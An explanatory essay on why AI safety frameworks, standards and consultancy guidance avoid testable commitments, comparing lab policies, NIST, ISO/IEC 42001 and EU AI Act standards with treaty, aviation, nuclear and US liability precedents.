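# Why AI safety guidance avoids falsifiable commitments, and how that could change

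## What makes a safety commitment testable?

AI safety guidance is published text on how to develop or use artificial intelligence safely. Standards bodies, consultancies and labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models) all write it. A lab's own policy on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, is usually called a safety framework. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and noted that most such risk management remains voluntary.

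A commitment in one of these texts is testable, or falsifiable, if an outsider could show with stated evidence that its maker had broken it. Two lines from safety frameworks, both about how often a company examines its models, show the difference:

- Amazon: "We conduct evaluations on an ongoing basis"
- Microsoft: models "will undergo leading indicator assessment at least every six months"

Both commitments appear in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve frameworks by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, and Microsoft's "leading indicator assessment" is a preliminary one used to decide whether a model needs closer inspection. If seven months passed without a test, Microsoft would have broken its promise, but Amazon would not clearly have broken its own, because no particular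 gap stops a programme from being "ongoing". Amazon also names two occasions for testing, during training and before deployment, so releasing a new model without any earlier test would break that part of its commitment. If Microsoft keeps its assessment dates private, however, an outsider may never learn of the gap.

### The parts of a commitment

A safety commitment that outsiders can check from start to finish has seven parts: the party it binds, the trigger (the capability, event or date that brings the duty into force), the required action, the deadline, the evidence used to decide whether the party complied, who makes that decision, and a rule on who may change the text.

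Most of these parts exist somewhere in the industry. Magic, which develops coding models, has an exact trigger, a score above 50% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. The companies that pledged in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks committed to something anyone can check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* could therefore list the signatories that had not published one, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. But companies usually keep control over the text. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

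Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 51%, so much of the detail missing from one framework is already published in another. The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. The frameworks also differed on who judges. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promised annual external audits of its compliance, while OpenAI reserved all final decisions for its leadership, including whether to accept leftover risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would tolerate. Future of Life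 Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described newer and fuller frameworks that still sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

In an invented example, a lab called Northlake starts with a familiar type of sentence: "We regularly evaluate our models and apply appropriate safeguards." A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Northlake's lawyers then add the parts of a testable commitment one at a time, which shows what each part contributes.

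| Part added | New wording | Way out that it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Party bound | "Northlake and every company it controls" | Releasing the model through a subsidiary |
| Trigger | "if a model scores 60% or more on version 2 of the named biology test" | Deciding after the test which score counts as dangerous |
| Required action | "a filter must block at least 990 of the 1,000 harmful requests in the agreed set" | Calling any measure at all "appropriate" |
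| Deadline | "before anyone outside the company can use the model" | Adding the filter some months after release |
| Evidence | "Northlake will publish both scores and the test dates on the day of release" | Keeping a bad result private |
| Judge | "an auditor named in advance reruns both tests, and the auditor's result stands" | Marking its own work |
| Change of text | "changes take effect after six months and never for a model already in training" | Rewriting the promise once a model nears 60% |

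The finished version reads:

> Northlake and every company it controls will test each new model before release. If a model scores 60% or more on version 2 of the named biology test, a filter must block at least 990 of the 1,000 harmful requests in the agreed set before anyone outside the company can use the model. Northlake will publish both scores and the test dates on the day of release. An auditor named in advance will rerun both tests, and the auditor's result is final. Changes to this promise take effect six months after they are published and never apply to a model already in training.

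An outsider could now tell if Northlake broke its commitment. The commitment might still not protect anyone, because a 60% score may be a poor indicator of real danger.

Some companies have edited their commitments in ways that make them harder to test. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and found that the newer one had dropped the numbers from a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The older version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, while the newer one mentions only "historical rates". Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several of its commitments, so it can keep them whether or not it acts.

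### Claims, promises and goals

Safety documents mix claims about the world that may be false, promises about conduct that may be broken, and goals that may be missed. Readers often mistake one for another.

In a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky claimed that even the most powerful models of the day could not yet pose catastrophic risks such as the spread of chemical or biological weapons. That claim can be tested against evidence about the models, but not against anyone's conduct. It soon came into doubt. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to build biological weapons.

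In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. If Anthropic went seven months without publishing one, it would have broken the promise even if its models had harmed no one. The same policy introduced a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a list of planned safety work. Anthropic describes the items on it as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says it will openly grade itself against them. It kept the quoted sentence in a later version of the policy.

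A goal can be checkable without being a promise. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of the roadmap's goals, one of which was to complete an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Missing that goal would not have broken a promise. Naver, a South Korean company, gives a number as exact as Microsoft's, but it uses the words "Our goal is" to introduce its plan to evaluate its systems every quarter.

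Many promises also depend on factual claims. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. To check whether OpenAI kept this promise, an outsider would have to determine what the model can do and how much risk remains. Amazon instead promises to apply safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. A test result is much easier to verify than a capability, but if a poor test misses the capability, Amazon has no duty to apply safeguards.

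### Obligation, precision and delegation

Lawyers and political scientists had already met this problem in treaties. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international agreements on three scales. Obligation is how strongly a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority they have given a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply it. An agreement can be high on one scale and low on the others.

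The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was fairly precise, but its signatories stated explicitly that it was not legally binding. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was a binding treaty, but its language was mostly general and sometimes only urged action. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added exact rules. Vague law can still work well when strong courts apply it. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and American courts have developed that phrase into a detailed body of precedent.

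Where no such judge exists, Abbott and colleagues observe, the parties governed by a vague rule usually interpret it themselves. Most labs are in that position. A voluntary framework is low on obligation and delegation, and its precision varies from sentence to sentence. A court decides what "appropriate safeguards" means in a statute, but a lab decides what it means in its own policy. Legislation can also change one of these dimensions without changing another. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish but lets them define their own thresholds.

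A vague rule can be stricter than an exact one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and understand "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less. A sign reading "drive slowly" would bring them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 would not slow them at all. Similarly, a lab with a vague rule and a cautious staff could behave better than a lab with an exact but undemanding rule. Abbott and colleagues still expect that, in the absence of delegation, most generally worded rules let the parties interpret them in their own interest. They add that vague language in treaties is usually deliberate rather than a drafting failure.

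### The if-then form

The best-known attempt to give safety promises a clear trigger is the if-then commitment. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer describes it as a developer's promise to have specific safeguards ready once a model gains a specific dangerous capability, and to delay deployment or development if it needs more time to prepare them. People who think dangerous capabilities are imminent and people who think they are decades away can both sign such a promise, because it requires little until the capability appears.

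Karnofsky works through one case in detail, triggered when a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person is assumed to have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Once a model has that ability, the developer may deploy it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from extracting the advice. The developer may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them has the model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even store it.

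Nobody can run the decisive experiment of giving novices the model and waiting to see whether they build a weapon. Developers use easier tests instead and try to trigger their safety obligations early. Anthropic's first policy, for example, required new tests whenever effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model, had grown fourfold, and aimed for a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute. Stelling and colleagues describe the ideal commitment as a pair of thresholds. When a measurable sign of risk reaches the first, the company must meet the second, which is set for a measurable sign that the safeguards work.

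The form goes back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a proposal that the organisation, then named ARC Evals, published after consulting several parties, and that Karnofsky helped to develop. A good policy, on this account, has five components:

- limits: the observations that would make further scaling unsafe;
- protections: the safeguards needed to contain the danger;
- evaluation: the procedures for catching early warning signs;
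- response: a readiness to pause if protections cannot catch up;
- accountability: ways for outsiders to verify and criticise what the developer does, and a guard against rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

Nearly all the parts of a testable commitment are here, although the last item is much looser than a named judge or a fixed notice period. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. Anthropic had published its own policy a week earlier. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company said that perhaps the policy's most notable aspect was its promise to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind.

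From the start, the proposal included an escape clause, a written condition under which the promise stops binding. It addressed the worry that careful developers would slow down while careless ones pressed ahead. Karnofsky's short version lets a company stop complying if some actor outside the system "is close to building more capable models than ours", and the company would judge what counts as close. Abbott and colleagues call treaty clauses of this type self-judging; most arms control agreements let a state withdraw once it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Under METR's stricter terms, the developer must first exhaust other ways of reducing the risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe. The duty to make that declaration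 is testable, but only by its recipients, because METR did not require a public announcement.

Karnofsky has since played down the need for strict enforceability. In *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), he described one original aim as a "forcing function". A company that had publicly said which safeguards it needed would work hard to have them ready, if only to avoid embarrassment. That mechanism doesn't need an ironclad promise, but the standard must be clear enough for people to notice when the company falls short.

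### Main commitments since 2023

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 26 September 2023 | METR, proposal for responsible scaling policies |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta) |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0 |
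| February 2025 | xAI, draft Risk Management Framework |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 |
| July 2025 | European Union, General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| August 2025 | xAI, Risk Management Framework |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 |
| 1 January 2026 | California, SB 53 in force |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 |

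## Why do standards bodies and consultancies write guidance that fits everyone?

Unlike a lab writing a safety framework for itself, standards bodies and consultancies write for organisations they may never meet, including banks, hospitals and software firms. Their guidance lacks many of the same parts of a testable commitment that lab frameworks lack, but for partly different reasons.

### What NIST and ISO leave to the reader

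The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote one of the most widely cited texts on the subject, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). One sentence in it has the if-then form: if an AI system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", the organisation should safely halt development and use until it can sufficiently control the risks. NIST's examples of unacceptable levels include severe harms that are already occurring and catastrophic risks that are present. But NIST doesn't give a probability or test result that would settle whether a catastrophic risk is present, or say who should decide.

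NIST says openly that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear. Where no guidelines exist, organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. Items that look strict can therefore depend on a limit the organisation sets for itself. Under one item, a system should be "demonstrated to be safe" and its remaining risk should not exceed the risk tolerance. If one hospital tolerates an AI scanner that misses one tumour in 100 and another tolerates one in ten, both could satisfy that item with very different scanners. NIST also lets users carry out most of the framework's functions in any order, so a company could test its system first and choose its tolerance afterwards.

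ISO/IEC 42001, published by two international standards bodies in 2023, is firmer in form. It uses "shall" where NIST uses "should", and an organisation can hire an outside body to certify that it complies. The Bureau of Indian Standards publishes an identical edition, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). An organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assess its risks against them, and get management's approval for any remaining risk. Its objectives must be "measurable (if practicable)". It must also explain why it left out any of the standard's listed controls, and it may answer that its own risk assessment found them unnecessary.

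The table sets NIST's stopping rule and ISO/IEC 42001 against the seven parts of a testable commitment.

| Part | NIST's stopping rule | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Party bound | Nobody, since use is voluntary | Any organisation that adopts it, within a scope the organisation sets |
| Trigger | "Unacceptable" risk, explained by examples | Risk that fails the organisation's own criteria |
| Required action | Stop developing and deploying | Treat the risk, or have management accept what remains |
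| Deadline | None | Dates the organisation chooses |
| Evidence | None specified | Internal records, mostly with no duty to publish |
| Judge | None named | Internal auditors, and a certifier if the organisation hires one |
| Change of text | NIST revises the framework; users revise their tolerance | ISO and IEC revise the standard; users revise their criteria |

A company still fails ISO/IEC 42001 certification if it has no documented risk assessment or no list of controls. But a company that sets lax criteria, records them properly and meets them can pass.

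### Process or result

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which requires an organisation to have certain processes without specifying the results they must achieve. A performance standard sets a measurable result but leaves the method open, so one for smoke alarms might require the alarm to sound before smoke reaches a stated density, whatever sensor it uses.

Standards bodies need consensus, which pushes them towards guidance about process. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. If a committee tried to set a maximum error rate for AI systems, a bank that screens millions of payments might want a different figure from a firm that makes cancer scanners, and a consumer group might want a lower one than either. Any of them might oppose a given number to the end, but all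 of them could accept a requirement that the error rate be "appropriate". For its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST held three workshops and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It wanted the framework to be "consensus-driven", "non-prescriptive" and applicable to any AI technology.

Companies can also ignore a voluntary standard if they dislike a strict number in it, so every number risks reducing the number of companies that adopt it. ISO designed ISO/IEC 42001 to apply to any organisation "regardless of size, type and nature", and the standard shares its clause titles and much of its wording with ISO's standards for quality and information security. That makes it easy to adopt alongside them, but leaves little room for a limit that only makes sense for one kind of AI.

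ISO and IEC's drafting rules appear to discourage vague guidance. They tell committees to include only requirements that somebody can verify, to specify performance where possible, and to avoid subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong". Although nobody can verify that a risk is "acceptable" in general, a management-system standard can meet the verification rule by requiring a company to write down what it considers acceptable, because an auditor can check that it did.

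Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, who study regulation, made a respectable argument for this approach in 2003. They said that rules about management suit cases where regulated firms differ widely and the results are hard to measure. Both are true of AI. NIST still takes this approach. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a draft NIST released in August 2026 gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests".

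### The European standards for the AI Act

In Europe, standards have legal weight. The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, drafts these standards.

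The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked for "objectively verifiable criteria", though only "where applicable". It described harmonised standards as performance-based, but its detailed instructions also allowed process-based specifications. It covered ten subjects and set a deadline of 31 August 2025, which the committee missed. By early December 2026, one of the standards had reached the Official Journal. The dates below come from Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker; the Finnish and German standards bodies (SFS (2026) and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*); and two iTeh Standards catalogue entries, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

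| Subject | Document | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted 12 July 2026; in force as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry, 10 May to 9 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public enquiry opened 7 May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public enquiry opened 28 May 2026 |
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 (planned) | Project began 4 August 2026 |

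The finished standard concerns process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and says it is not specific to any sector. A limit on acceptable risk would naturally go in the risk-management draft, but in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the committee requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk and "does not specify acceptable risk levels" itself.

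Accuracy is the subject best suited to numbers, but work on a separate standard for it has barely started. Even here, the Commission mainly asked for rules that make providers "select, declare, and reliably measure" their own accuracy levels, though it left room for set levels for particular kinds of system "where justified". A standard with no numbers of its own might still lead companies to publish exact ones. If a company had to declare that its system reads 97% of licence plates correctly, for example, a customer could test the claim.

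Consensus also took time. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, listed consensus-building among the causes of the delay and called JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed, as an exceptional measure, to let a draft skip the final formal vote if its public enquiry was positive, and to hold comments from the enquiry for the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

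EU legislators then postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) and in force since 27 July 2026, cites "the delayed preparation of standards" among the reasons for the amendment. The Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

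Outsiders have also questioned who sits on the committee and how much of its work the public can see. After a complaint about both issues, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported on 27 November.

### Can a standards body be liable for its standard?

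A drafter might also avoid numbers for fear of a lawsuit. American courts have occasionally held a standards body liable for injuries to people who never dealt with it.

In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a verdict for a man who had contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984, before a direct test for the virus existed. The association had not recommended an available substitute, which was to test blood for hepatitis B antibodies that many HIV carriers also had. It inspected and accredited blood banks and set standards that hospitals and regulators relied on. The jury assigned the association 30% of the fault, making its share of the damages $405,000.

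In *Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000), a Washington appeals court upheld a verdict against a swimming pool trade association. The association's standard set out which diving boards suited which pools, and a young man was paralysed after diving from a board into a pool that met the standard. The association knew from research that this combination of board and pool was dangerous for some divers, but it didn't change the standard or warn people.

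Other courts have refused to impose a duty. A New Jersey court ruled for the same pool association in *Meyers v. Donnatacci* (1987). A federal court in Louisiana ruled for the National Fire Protection Association in *Commerce & Industry Insurance v. Grinnell* (1999), which followed a warehouse fire. In *Bailey v. Edward Hines Lumber* (1999), an Illinois appeals court ruled for a group that had published advice on bracing roof trusses. A recurring reason was that these groups could not make anyone follow their recommendations.

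A lawyer advising an AI standards committee could find one argument for vague guidance in these cases and one against it. An exact specification can turn out to be dangerous, as the pool association's did. A committee would be in a similar position if it published a safe score on a biology test, then learned that dangerous models were scoring below it and kept quiet. But the blood banks' association lost because it had failed to require something specific, so vaguer wording would not have saved it. Both losing defendants had strong influence over an industry and reason to know of a danger. A standards body can reduce its legal risk by keeping its standard voluntary and leaving inspection to others, but also by revising the standard promptly when it learns of a hazard.

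NIST's own liability does little to explain why its framework is open-ended. Federal law bars most negligence claims over a US agency's policy judgments, yet the framework is at least as open-ended as ISO's. The companies that comment on NIST's drafts have more to fear from lawsuits. In December 2025 NIST released a draft on AI and cybersecurity, and Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* warned that it could become "a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies, and plaintiffs". An injured person's lawyer can cite a precise number in a voluntary text against a company, even if the company never adopted the text. Companies therefore have a reason to argue for softer wording while a standard is still in draft.

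### What consultancies publish

Large consultancies turn these standards into frameworks and articles for clients. KPMG built its Trusted AI framework around ten qualities, including fairness, reliability and safety. For reliability, KPMG says systems should work consistently, as intended, and at the desired level of precision, but the client decides what that level is. Deloitte's Trustworthy AI framework is a similar list, with headings such as "robust and reliable" and "safe and secure". In an article on ISO/IEC 42001, EY calls it "crucial" to build an AI management system into an organisation's existing operations. A company could follow all of this advice without knowing what error rate is acceptable.

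The firms also hedge their factual claims. In a February 2026 alert, KPMG (2026) wrote that NIST's cybersecurity draft "may potentially serve as a benchmark". KPMG used both "may" and "potentially", so no later event could show the statement to be wrong.

Consultancies also use disclaimers to limit reliance on their guidance. In their usual notices, KPMG describes such material as general and warns readers not to act on it without professional advice about their own situation, EY tells readers not to rely on its publications as professional advice, and Deloitte disclaims responsibility for losses suffered by anyone who relies on its publications. For paid work, the firms limit their liability by contract. Deloitte's engagement letters in the United States have commonly capped its liability at the fees the client paid, except in cases of bad faith or intentional misconduct.

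Writing one text for many clients is reason enough to leave out numbers, because the right number differs between clients. Suppose a consultancy advises that an AI system should raise false alarms in no more than 1% of cases. A bank that checks ten million payments a day could then wrongly block 100,000 of them daily. A clinic that screens 200 patients a week for cancer would have at most two unnecessary follow-ups, and might gladly accept ten if the system then missed fewer tumours. The consultancy could work out a separate figure for each client, but it charges for that work, and it can give away a general framework because the framework leaves that work out.

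This explanation is inferred from the texts and the business model. There is little evidence about motives because, although the disclaimers are public, the drafting discussions and most of the reports that clients pay for are private. Some of those reports may contain exact thresholds. Marketing, caution about lawsuits and not knowing the right number would all produce much the same public document.

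### When the same firms need exact criteria

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC are also audit firms, and vague wording is a problem for them in that business. Before an auditor can give an opinion on something other than financial statements, the international standard ISAE 3000 requires "suitable criteria", meaning benchmarks that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. American rules add that criteria must allow reasonably consistent measurement, which means two competent auditors who look at the same facts should reach similar conclusions.

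"The company applies appropriate safeguards" would fail that test unless someone defined "appropriate". Northlake's invented promise that a filter will block at least 990 of 1,000 agreed requests would do much better. The requirement protects the auditor, who signs the conclusion and may have to defend it. It does not make the criteria demanding, because a company may write its own. If Northlake had promised to block ten of the 1,000 requests, an auditor could still confirm that it kept the promise.

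In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee for a report to a government department after a reader found errors that could be checked. The report, which cost about A$440,000, was on the computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI model and cut the list of sources from 141 to 127. The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

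The case concerned a paid report, so it is only indirect evidence about published AI guidance. But it does show that exact claims are easier to check than vague ones. Rudge could prove that a cited book did not exist because a citation is exact. A recommendation to strengthen governance is much harder to prove wrong, even if it is bad advice, so any firm that compares the two risks has a reason to prefer the recommendation.

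### Is general guidance good enough?

The best argument for general guidance is that many organisations lack basic processes. NIST asks them to keep an inventory of their AI systems, assign responsibility for them and plan how to shut them down. A company that doesn't know which AI systems it runs will gain more from that advice than from an exact threshold it can't measure. This advice also stays useful for longer. NIST published its framework in January 2023, before GPT-4 came out, and keeping an inventory is still a good idea. A threshold tied to one test can become useless when the test becomes too easy for newer models. NIST expected to formally review the framework by 2028, and its *AI RMF Core* (2023) now carries a notice that a revision is in progress.

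Process standards have worked elsewhere. A 2005 study by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that American factories certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, cut their toxic emissions more than they would have without certification. The researchers could measure this only because US law separately required the factories to report their emissions. There is no comparable public record of harm from AI, and NIST left evaluation of its own framework's effectiveness to "future NIST activities", so the claim that the framework makes AI safer remains plausible but largely untested.

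Aviation and nuclear power show that regulators can go further and set numbers for very rare disasters. In aviation, US rules require that a system failure that would cause a catastrophe be "extremely improbable". Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration in 1988 translated that into roughly one in a billion per flight hour. European guidance explains where the figure came from:

- Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe causes happened about once per million flight hours.
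- About one in ten of these came from the aircraft's systems, which gives one per ten million hours.
- Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures. Sharing the risk equally among them gives one per billion hours for each.

Nobody could confirm a rate of one failure per billion flight hours by flying one aircraft until it failed, because that would take about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts. If three independent units each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation only works if the units fail independently. Three copies of one AI model would tend to fail on the same input at the same moment, so multiplying their failure rates would greatly underestimate how often all three fail together.

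Aviation regulators faced a similar problem with ordinary software, which has no parts that wear out at a known rate. The industry standard DO-178C calls for stricter development and testing the more dangerous a software fault would be, and regulators generally do not ask manufacturers to prove a failure rate for the software. Aviation therefore has both kinds of rule, and it uses process rules for software, the area that most resembles AI.

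Nuclear regulators also began with a comparison to everyday risk. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people who live near a plant. Its staff later used a simpler benchmark of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. These are goals for regulation as a whole, and a plant does not lose its licence for missing one. The Commission's binding limits apply to more directly physical quantities. For example, its long-standing rule for emergency cooling caps the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel at 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

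Outsiders can compare the benchmark with the accident record. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and at least five had suffered severe core damage (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). That is about one per 2,900 reactor-years, a rate more than three times the American benchmark. Most of those reactors were outside the United States and never subject to the benchmark, but because it is a number, outsiders could make a comparison that a promise of "appropriate" reactor safety would not allow.

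Aviation and nuclear power had advantages that AI lacks: decades of accident reports, parts with known failure rates, designs that stayed in service for years, and regulators who could ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor. AI developers replace their models within months, and attackers change tactics when a safeguard blocks them. AI has no history of catastrophes from which to estimate a base rate, and experts disagree about which measurements would predict a catastrophe.

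These gaps rule out a credible one-in-a-billion figure for AI, but a standard could still set limits more like the one on fuel temperature. It could fix how many requests in an agreed set a filter must block, or how many hours a company has to report a serious incident, without anyone estimating the chance of a disaster. It would still be difficult to please every industry at once, but the European Commission has already allowed a way around that. Its request to JTC 21 permits "vertical specifications", which apply to one sector or use, so a committee could agree on an error rate for cancer scanners without consulting banks.

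## How does the law treat exact promises and vague ones?

In the United States, a company doesn't usually break the law just by breaking a safety promise it published voluntarily. California's SB 53 is an exception for the large developers it covers. Where no such law applies, anyone challenging a broken promise has to rely on an existing kind of legal claim. The four that matter most for AI labs are securities fraud, a misleading prospectus, consumer deception and negligence.

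### From a broken promise to a lawsuit

The first three claims require a false or misleading statement, and a promise does not become one just because the company later breaks it. Suppose Northlake, the invented lab, promises in January to test every model and then skips a test in October. The January promise was fraudulent only if Northlake never intended to keep it. Lawyers would look harder at Northlake's later statements. If it told customers in November that all its models had passed the promised tests, it made a false statement of fact.

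Investors can sue for securities fraud under Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. They have to prove that:

- the company made a false or misleading statement about something a reasonable investor would consider important;
- it meant to deceive, or was extremely reckless about the truth;
- the statement had a connection with the purchase or sale of shares;
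- they relied on the statement;
- they lost money, and the falsehood caused the loss.

For widely traded shares, courts presume that the market price reflected the company's public statements, so investors don't have to show that they read those statements. The statements can include a safety policy on a website as well as a financial report.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much stricter. It covers the registration statement, which a company files with the SEC before it sells shares to the public and which includes the prospectus. A buyer has to show that the registration statement contained an important untrue statement, or left out a fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The buyer generally doesn't have to prove intent or reliance, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake. If Northlake sold shares at $50 and they were worth $35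 when a buyer sued, the buyer could claim $15 a share, minus any part of the fall that Northlake proved had another cause.

Consumer deception is even easier to prove in one respect, because nobody needs to have lost money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decisions. In 2020 the FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption" while keeping keys that could have let it see customers' meetings. Zoom settled. Similar state laws can cover statements outside advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let a man sue Nike over statements it had made in press releases and letters about working conditions.

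An injured person can sue a company for negligence even if the company made no statement. They must show that the company owed a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused the injury. The company's own safety policy can be evidence of what careful conduct looks like, though most American courts do not treat it as the legal standard.

In *Wal-Mart v. Wright* (2002), a shopper had slipped on a puddle in a store's garden area, and a jury awarded her $420,000 after a deduction for her share of the fault. The trial judge had told the jurors that breaches of Wal-Mart's store manual tended to show what the company itself recognised as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial, reasoning that a company may set itself stricter rules than the law demands and should not lose a case simply for breaking them.

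### When is a statement too vague to sue on?

Puffery is a statement too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, so it cannot support a claim of deception. When Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the slogan on its own was just an opinion. Courts apply the same idea to what companies tell investors about ethics and safety.

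Hewlett-Packard strengthened its code of conduct after a 2006 scandal in which its investigators had obtained phone records under false pretences. In 2010 its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after an inquiry found that he had broken the code, partly through inaccurate expense reports. Investors argued that by promoting the code, the company had implied that its leaders followed it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected this argument in *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017). It called the code "inherently aspirational" and worried that the investors' theory could turn any corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud.

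The statements in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) were closer to those in AI safety documents. Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements". In 2016 regulators found serious compliance failures and temporarily stopped it from enrolling new customers in its Medicare plans, and its shares fell. The Second Circuit, in New York, threw out the investors' case because the statements were too generic to rely on. A lab that says it has "policies and procedures to manage catastrophic risk" is using almost the same wording.

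Investors did better against Massey Energy, a coal company. In April 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people. Massey had published the rate of injuries that made its workers miss work, and claimed it was better than the industry average. Investors alleged that the published rate understated injuries and that the company knew of serious safety violations. A federal judge in West Virginia refused to dismiss their case in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million.

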